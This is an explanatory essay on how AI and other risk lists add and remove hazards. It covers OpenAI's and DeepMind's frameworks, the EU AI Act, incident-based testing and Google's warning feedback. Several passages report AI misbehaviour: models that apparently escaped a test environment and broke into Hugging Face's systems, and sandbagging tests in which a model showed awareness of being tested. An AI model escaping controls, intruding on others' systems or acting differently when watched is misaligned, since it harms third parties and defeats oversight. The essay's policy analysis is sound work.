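OpenAI listed the hazard again 13 months after removing it. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. The document summarises OpenAI's safety practices for the European code and serves as the company's published framework under a California law. The Preparedness Framework remains in use beside it.

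The new document defines severe harm much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds are at least 20 times as high for deaths and at least 100 times as high for damage. Part of the disagreement over what belongs on a list is about how much harm counts as severe.

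OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", says that it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Nuclear weapons have also returned to the list, but although the heading names them, the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

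Under the European code, companies are supposed to set measurable tiers for each of four named risks, including manipulation. OpenAI may have set some in the fuller version it gives regulators. Judging by the public document, the law put manipulation back on the list but did not produce a test or a threshold for it. The practical arrangements for manipulation were much the same as in April 2025, although a count of entries would suggest that OpenAI had reversed the cut.

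In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's cut, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the new threshold if it could be misused to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm. Google has since tested models against this threshold, and reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

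In 2026, DeepMind researchers published experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. They measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how often it succeeded in changing what people believed or did. How often a model used the tactics did not reliably predict how often it succeeded, so a company that only counted manipulative sentences could rank its models in the wrong order. The results also differed between topics such as finance and health.

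| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 decision | Removed persuasion | Added harmful manipulation |
| Capability threshold | None published | One |
| Main safeguard named | Monitoring and usage rules after release | Tests before release, with safeguards if a model reaches the threshold |

DeepMind's decision shows that a company can write a threshold for this hazard and test for it, but not that Google's users are safer. No published study compares how much manipulation people encounter in the two companies' products. A threshold set at severe harm may also never be reached, in which case it would have as little effect as OpenAI's old "medium" rating. OpenAI saved the cost of repeated experiments on thousands of people, but it lost a regular measurement that could have shown when monitoring was no longer enough.

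### What became of autonomy

Demoting long-range autonomy had consequences sooner. OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction. It became a research category, but the framework still links it to hacking, which is tracked, because a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for days might escape the controls around it.

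| Date | Long-range autonomy at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Becomes a research category |
| February 2026 | No robust tests; no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex has it |
| April 2026 | No evidence that GPT-5.5 has it |
| July 2026 | Two models leave a test environment and break into another company's systems |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra's autonomy and hacking ability require safeguards inside OpenAI |

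The trouble began with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework's table of safeguards calls for protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before a model at that level is used on a large scale inside the company. The neighbouring column mentions the danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said this wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the protection only for models with both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy. It also said it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

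The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the California law that requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied this and said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove that. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the framework's wording ambiguous. The framework's table includes a condition in the risk column but not in the safeguards column, so each side could point to part of the table.

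The more important problem is that OpenAI treated uncertainty in opposite ways. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it took a lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguard. Cybersecurity was a tracked category with a threshold to rule out, while autonomy was a research category without one. Autonomy remained in the framework, but because it was hard to measure, OpenAI did not apply a safeguard that depended on it.

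In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI again found no evidence that the model was autonomous enough to escape or sabotage research. It based this on substitute tests and on the model's tendency to lose track of its goals. Three months later, newer models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They had reportedly worked on their own for days, as Nolan recounts in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*. The Midas Project asked where the missing safeguards were. OpenAI did not answer directly, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers.

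The incident involved more capable models, so it doesn't prove that the April assessment was wrong. No one can know whether a tracked category for autonomy would have prevented it, because OpenAI might have set the threshold too high or built a test that missed the behaviour. But with a tracked category, someone would have had to decide in advance how much autonomy was too much.

By September, the question was partly resolved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the framework requires safeguards even for use inside the company, because of the model's ability to hack and to act autonomously. These include monitoring that can summon staff to stop a task, and alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use. In August, OpenAI had also said that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework, and that it would revise the framework.

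Sandbagging fared better as a research category. OpenAI had Apollo Research, an outside testing group, look for it in GPT-5.5. This was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not deliberately underperform on one set of tasks designed to elicit sandbagging. On another test, however, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness of an alignment test in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to do badly. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model has detected the test. Sandbagging was hard to measure, but researchers made some progress because someone was responsible for trying.

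A company could avoid the problem with autonomy by writing down what it will do while a test is missing. For example, until a test shows otherwise, it could assume that any model rated High in cybersecurity can also act alone. A wrong assumption would cost the company money, which would give it a reason to build the test.

### From six named risks to four in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which arise from the models' advanced capabilities and can spread widely, including to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains how a company can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

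| First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Named |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Named |
| Loss of control | Named |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Named, as harmful manipulation |
| Automated AI research | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Not named; companies have to consider risks to fundamental rights |

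The biggest dispute was over the third draft, from March 2025. It still required every signatory to assess the first four risks, but moved discrimination to a second list that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, protested to the Commission that a code of practice should not make optional what legislators had made part of the law. They called the change dangerous and undemocratic. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil rights group, objected that companies would have little reason to look at risks to fundamental rights if they did not have to.

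The Act gives both sides some support. Its definition of systemic risk explicitly mentions fundamental rights, which favours the critics, but it also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, old program that screens job applicants can discriminate as badly as a large new one, and the Act has separate rules for hiring software. On that reading, discrimination is a serious hazard but mostly belongs on a different list.

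The final text was a compromise. It requires every signatory to assess the four named risks and to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include discrimination, privacy, the environment and the concentration of power. But each company decides for itself whether any of these is a systemic risk of its model.

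OpenAI's governance framework gives an early indication of how that works. OpenAI describes a broad search for risks that draws on outside experts and government agencies, but it lists only the required minimum, the four categories that the code names, although it was free to add more. It says the list could change, and the full version may discuss other risks. In this one case, at least, naming a hazard seems to matter more than a general duty to look for hazards.

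With the shorter list, companies had four risks to analyse in depth, and their reports became easier to compare. The list also still included manipulation, which OpenAI had already dropped. The main drawback is that assessments of the largest models are no longer guaranteed to cover discrimination. No outcome data show whether those models discriminate more as a result, and the code does not require the measurements needed to find out.

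### How the AI Act adds and removes high-risk uses

The AI Act covers hiring software in another list, which sets out "high-risk" uses of AI in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and critical infrastructure. Developers of these systems have extra duties, such as risk management and human oversight. Article 7 lets the Commission change the list without a new law, and is a rare example of a written rule for both adding and removing AI hazards.

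| To add a use | To remove a use |
|---|---|
| It falls within one of the eight existing areas | It no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Its risk is at least as great as that of uses already on the list | Removing it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law |

Both conditions in each column must hold. The Commission judges the risk by 11 criteria, including how widely people use the system, how much it acts on its own, whether those affected can opt out, whether they can reverse a bad outcome, and whether other laws already protect them. Another criterion is the harm the system has already caused, but well-founded concern about likely harm also counts, so a new hazard can be added to the list before it has harmed anyone. The Commission also considers the system's benefit to individuals and society, which OpenAI's five criteria leave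 out.

Removing a use from the list is harder than adding one. Suppose the least risky use on the list scores 40 on some scale, and anything above 10 is a significant risk. A new use that scores 25 can't be added, because it is less risky than everything on the list. But if a listed use falls from 40 to 25, the Commission can't remove it, because its risk is still significant. The Act has no such scale, and the Commission has to weigh the criteria as a whole. The higher bar for removal protects people from hasty deletions, but it also means the list will tend to grow, as safety paperwork does.

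The second condition for removal, which requires checking what else would protect people once the entry is gone, is the more useful one for other lists. If a separate law on medical devices covered a system just as well, the Commission could drop the duplicate entry without making patients less safe. OpenAI could have made the same check for persuasion, which would have meant comparing a usage policy with a threshold that could stop a release.

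The Act also narrows entries without deleting them. Under Article 6, a system in one of the eight areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents or detects duplicates. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. An employer's program that ranks job applicants is therefore subject to the extra duties, but one that only files applications by date can be exempt.

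Article 7 also limits additions. The Commission can add a use only within the eight areas, so adding a dangerous use outside them would require new legislation. Parliament and the member states' governments can each block a change, normally within three months. The Commission must also review the list every year, a schedule that suits hiring software better than a hazard that changes as fast as AI cyberattacks.

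## Keeping removed hazards recoverable and testing the shorter list

The clinic company moved 180 of its 240 entries off the register without erasing any of them. It can reverse those decisions only if people can find a removed entry, understand why it was removed and notice when the reason no longer holds. The company also needs to check that the 60 remaining entries work better than the original 240.

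### What to record when an entry leaves

The record should include the entry's original wording, because a rewrite may leave out what first worried its author. It should also give the reason for removal, the evidence, the names of those who decided and those who disagreed, a review date, and a reinstatement trigger, which is an observation, chosen in advance, that returns the entry to the active list. Here is an invented record for a premature hazard.

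| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Original wording | "Bots asking our bot for meds, who checks?" |
| Rewritten entry | A patient's AI agent requests a repeat prescription, the assistant orders it, and nobody notices that the patient should have stopped taking the drug |
| Reason for removal | Premature: the assistant can't order prescriptions |
| Evidence | On 1 December 2026, the assistant had no access to the prescribing system. In November, 12 of 40,000 messages came from declared AI agents |
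| Decided by | Head of product safety, with approval from a pharmacist outside the product team |
| Dissent | A clinic nurse thinks 12 is too low, because patients may not mention that an agent wrote their message |
| Next review | 1 March 2027 |
| Reinstatement trigger | Anyone requests prescribing access for the assistant, or a similar product orders a drug that no clinician checked |
| Who watches for it | The engineer who approves access requests, using a question on the request form, and the head of product safety, who reads incident reports |
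| What happens next | The entry returns to the register within two days, and the assistant gets no access until someone has tested a safeguard |

The nurse's objection improved the trigger. The team had considered waiting until agents wrote 1% of messages, but undeclared agents would have made that count unreliable.

Two people looking at the same facts should be able to agree on whether a trigger has occurred. "AI agents become much more capable" is too vague for that. The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time to build the safeguard. If that takes six weeks, the launch of the new feature or an injury to a patient is far too late. For a hazard that depends on what a model can do, the trigger can be a test score somewhat below the dangerous level. The review date is there in case the hazard develops in a way nobody foresaw.

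A vague reason for removing a hazard makes it hard to choose a trigger for restoring it. OpenAI, for example, did not specify which of its criteria persuasion failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would qualify it again.

Most removals need less paperwork than this. A duplicate needs only a link to the merged entry, and an out-of-scope entry needs only the name of its new owner. That leaves the clinic company with 60 full records to write, of which 24 are for archived entries and 36 are for the watch list. At 15 minutes each, they take 15 hours.

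### Checking the list against past incidents

The team should first check whether the shorter list still covers past incidents. Suppose the company has records of 50 incidents, of which the long list covers 46 (92%) and the short one 44 (88%). The team should read the two incidents that only the long list covers instead of debating the percentages. If a patient got the wrong opening hours in one, the company may accept losing coverage of it. If a message about chest pain waited overnight in the other, the company should restore the entry that covered it. The team should read the four incidents that neither list covers just as carefully, since they may reveal a bigger gap than the one the pruning created.

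Testing a list against past incidents can easily overstate how well it covers hazards. Its editors may have written entries in response to those same incidents, so newer incidents make a fairer test. A vague entry such as "inaccurate output" also matches almost any incident, so the team should count a match only if work on the entry could plausibly have prevented the incident.

Hospitals have run this kind of test on failure mode and effects analysis, a method in which a team maps a process and lists how each step could fail. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) checked lists that two hospital teams had made for the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) did the same for lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre.

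| | Antibiotics | Lung radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 3 years | 2 years |
| Incidents checked | 22 | 38 |
| Covered by the lists | 13 (59%) | 25 (66%) |
| Most common omission | Doses not given (7) | Delays (6) |

Doses not given were the most commonly reported failure with the antibiotics, but neither team had listed them. With only 22 incidents, the true coverage could be from about 39% to 77%. The teams also rated failures as more severe and more frequent than did the staff who reported similar incidents. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst outcome, while the staff had seen what happened.

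At the cancer centre, nine of the 13 missed incidents were delays or problems with appointment times. If those were out of scope, the list covered 25 of the remaining 29 incidents, or 86%. The team therefore has to settle the scope before it calculates a score. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four entries to their list of 36 after this exercise. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a trial of a reporting system linked to the hazard database. This link would let a hospital repeat the check whenever a new report arrives.

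The company can't use past incidents to test entries about disasters that have never happened. It could delete all those entries and its list would still cover 44 of the 50 incidents.

### Estimating what everyone has missed

Two teams can estimate how many hazards nobody has listed by searching without seeing the register or each other's work, then checking how many hazards both found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many fish in the next have marks.

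Suppose team A finds 40 real hazards, team B finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. Team B found 28 of team A's 40, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all the hazards that exist, the total is:

40 × 35 ÷ 28 = 50

Together the teams have found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 hazards, so about three remain unfound. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a correction for small numbers to estimate infections from two databases. The same correction gives an estimated total of 49.9 hazards here. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 54, so the teams could have missed about seven hazards by chance alone.

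The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a hazard's chance of being on the other. That assumption fails when the teams share blind spots. Suppose the product has 100 hazards, and neither team would think of 50 of them. Team A finds 80% of the other 50 and team B finds 70%. Team A again lists 40 hazards and team B lists 35, with 28 on both lists. The formula again gives a total of 50, although the teams have missed 53 of the 100 hazards.

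Keeping the teams apart doesn't remove blind spots they already share. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed 27 versions from two universities in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They found that each version was extremely reliable, but that two or more versions failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. The antibiotic teams had the same problem when they both left missed doses off their lists. Two hazard teams that use the same language model to suggest entries will probably share its blind spots too.

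Poor matching and spurious entries instead make the estimate too high. The antibiotic teams listed 50 failures each and had only 17 in common, which gives an estimate of 147. Some of the unmatched failures may have been the same failure in different words, in which case 147 is too high. In the first example, if each team had also listed ten spurious hazards that the other did not, the estimate would have risen from 50 to 80. Teams should therefore screen out spurious entries and merge duplicates before they count.

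Using more teams helps. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease counts, recommends at least three sources, because researchers can't assess the dependence between two sources without a third. In software inspections, *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. El Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about using two inspectors. In their simulations, a version that allows for differences in inspectors' ability led to better decisions about whether to search again than a policy of never doing so. The clinic company should treat 50 as a rough minimum and choose teams with different backgrounds, perhaps one of engineers and one of nurses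 and patients. It can then check how many of the 47 hazards appear on its short register.

### Whether people do better with the shorter list

The third test is whether people make better decisions, respond faster to serious hazards or complete more safeguards, because a list can pass the first two tests and still make no difference to anyone's work.

Shortening the list can raise the completion rate even if staff do no more work. If they complete 30 safeguards in the six months before the cut and 30 in the six months after it, the rate rises from 30 out of 240 (12.5%) to 30 out of 60 (50%). The company should follow the same 60 hazards through both periods, and look at the slowest response times as well as the median. It should also count how often an entry led the release board to delay or change a release, and ask someone outside the company whether those decisions were sound.

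A company with many products could shorten a random half of its hazard registers first and compare them with the rest. The comparison would separate the effect of the cut from changes that affect every product, such as new staff.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, an article by Google engineers, describes a week in 2009 when hundreds of the company's engineers reviewed warnings from FindBugs, a program that looks for mistakes in code. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Google's analysis teams now measure their success by the defects people fix rather than by the number of warnings.

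### Removing warnings that users reject

Google's later system, Tricorder, lets users' reactions decide which warnings survive. Tricorder runs many small programs, called analyzers, that check code for likely mistakes. Their warnings appear when an engineer submits a change for a colleague to review. Either person can click "Not useful", the reviewer can click "Please fix", and the engineer can sometimes apply a suggested fix with a click. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, define an analyzer's not-useful rate as:

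"Not useful" clicks ÷ all "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix" clicks

At 10%, the analyzer goes on probation and its author has to show progress. Above 25%, the Tricorder team may turn it off at once. Authors know these rules before they contribute an analyzer, and Sadowski and colleagues think the threat motivates them to fix problems. By 2018 the team was disabling analyzers above 10% until their authors improved them, though it rarely had to disable one permanently. The 10% figure was "somewhat arbitrary" at first, according to Google's article. Analyzers that suit only some projects remain available as options, and by 2018 about 2,500 projects had turned on at least one.

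In 2014, the overall not-useful rate was typically around 5%. After the team began showing one check to engineers, the number of violations in Google's code fell sharply, including in code written before then. There was no control group, but violations of several other checks fell similarly or stopped increasing.

Clicks are an imperfect measure, as Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge. People often ignore a bad warning without clicking, or fix a real problem in their own editor. A click can also mean that a warning is correct but badly worded, and deleting it would then remove a correct check. For example, one check correctly warned engineers when they passed too many values to a function that inserts values into text. About once a week, somebody reported the warning as wrong, and in every case they had used placeholders other than "%s", the only kind the function accepted. The team changed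 the message to state the rule directly, and the complaints stopped.

The owners of a hazard register could add a "Not useful" button and require a reason, such as a duplicate, a confusing description or the wrong owner. They shouldn't copy the 10% limit, because a register may have only ten readers, and a single irritated reader would reach it. They can use the clicks to choose entries for review, but a person should make the decision.

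### What feedback can't show about rare catastrophes

Google wants its coding warnings to occur with "a small but noticeable frequency". That is sensible for coding mistakes, but the same rule would exclude from an AI hazard list every catastrophe that has not happened yet. Users can report only what they encounter, and a rare disaster may not happen for years.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean record provides. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a given level of risk or half that level, and it then gets through 520 test prompts without causing harm. The right-hand column converts Kaur's results into probabilities.

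| Harm rate if the system is risky | Chance that it is risky after 520 clean results |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% |

A clean record is strong evidence for common harms but hardly changes the assessment of rare ones, so a year without complaints about a catastrophe entry is weak evidence too.

Deliberate attempts to cause the failure can be far more informative. In one of Kaur's illustrations, skilled testers succeed against an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed attempt lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. Real testers' success rates are harder to know, but the example shows why a company should assign someone to test for a catastrophic hazard before removing it from the list.

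Testing more sessions lowers the chance of meeting a new kind of failure later, but slowly. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a method for determining when the chance of meeting a new kind of failure in the next session has dropped below a chosen limit. When they tried it on records of real coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to confirm that the chance was below 10%. The method also treats minor failures and disasters alike. Li and colleagues point out that no method based on sampling can put a limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if an extremely unlikely one could do unlimited harm.

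User feedback and clean test results alone should therefore never justify removing a catastrophic hazard. Whoever proposes the removal should have to name the step that can't happen, as the clinic company does before archiving an entry.

### How pruning goes wrong

Some removals are mistakes, and others serve the interests of the people making them. The warning signs below are easier to spot across many removals than in a single one.

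| Problem | How it shows | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting to reduce liability or cost | Removals cluster before releases and audits, or involve unusually expensive safeguards | Approval by someone whose pay and targets don't depend on the release |
| Cutting what is hard to measure | "No test exists" is a common reason for removal | An owner, a deadline for a test and a precaution until then |
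| Dropping harms to people not in the room | The remaining entries mention customers but hardly anyone else | Review by people who could be harmed |
| Watch lists nobody reads | Reviews are overdue, or one person completes 36 in five minutes | Triggers built into forms that staff already use |
| The list grows back | More entries join than leave every quarter | A limit on the working list |

There is little direct evidence that these safeguards work on hazard lists. Independent approval is standard when a process plant deletes an alarm, but it doesn't help if the approver accepts every deletion. The clinic company can test the approver the same way it tests its reviewers, by including a few hazards known to be real among the proposed deletions.

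The antibiotic study offers some support for asking outsiders. Of 70 staff invited to join the teams, 14 took part. Shebl and colleagues later sent the results to the other 56. Three replied, all senior doctors, and one pointed out failures missing from the results, including some involving allergy checks. That reply is encouraging, but the other 53 people did not respond, and only staff had been invited. A company that wants patients' views will probably have to pay them for their time and arrange a meeting instead of emailing a spreadsheet.

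The evidence is better for putting triggers where people already work. In 2006, Google displayed FindBugs warnings on a separate dashboard, updated every night. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the page. Warnings became much more effective once they appeared during code review, although Google also improved their quality, so placement was only part of the reason. A watch list in its own spreadsheet is likely to be neglected as the dashboard was. The clinic company's question is on the access form, so the right engineer sees it at the right moment. Once a year, someone could submit a fake access request to check that the entry comes back.

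Google has controlled the quality of its warnings without limiting the number of analyzers. Tricorder had about 30 analyzers in 2015 and 146 by January 2018. By then, engineers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, applying about 3,000 fixes and clicking "Not useful" 250 times, so the not-useful rate was about 3%. But an engineer sees only the warnings about the code under review, while the clinic company's board has to read the whole register, so the register needs a length limit as well as quality control. With a limit of 60 entries, for example, someone would have to choose which entry to remove to make room for a new hazard. The limit shouldn't apply to the archive, and the register should be allowed to exceed it for one quarter when a severe new hazard is added, so that nobody has to remove another serious entry in a hurry.
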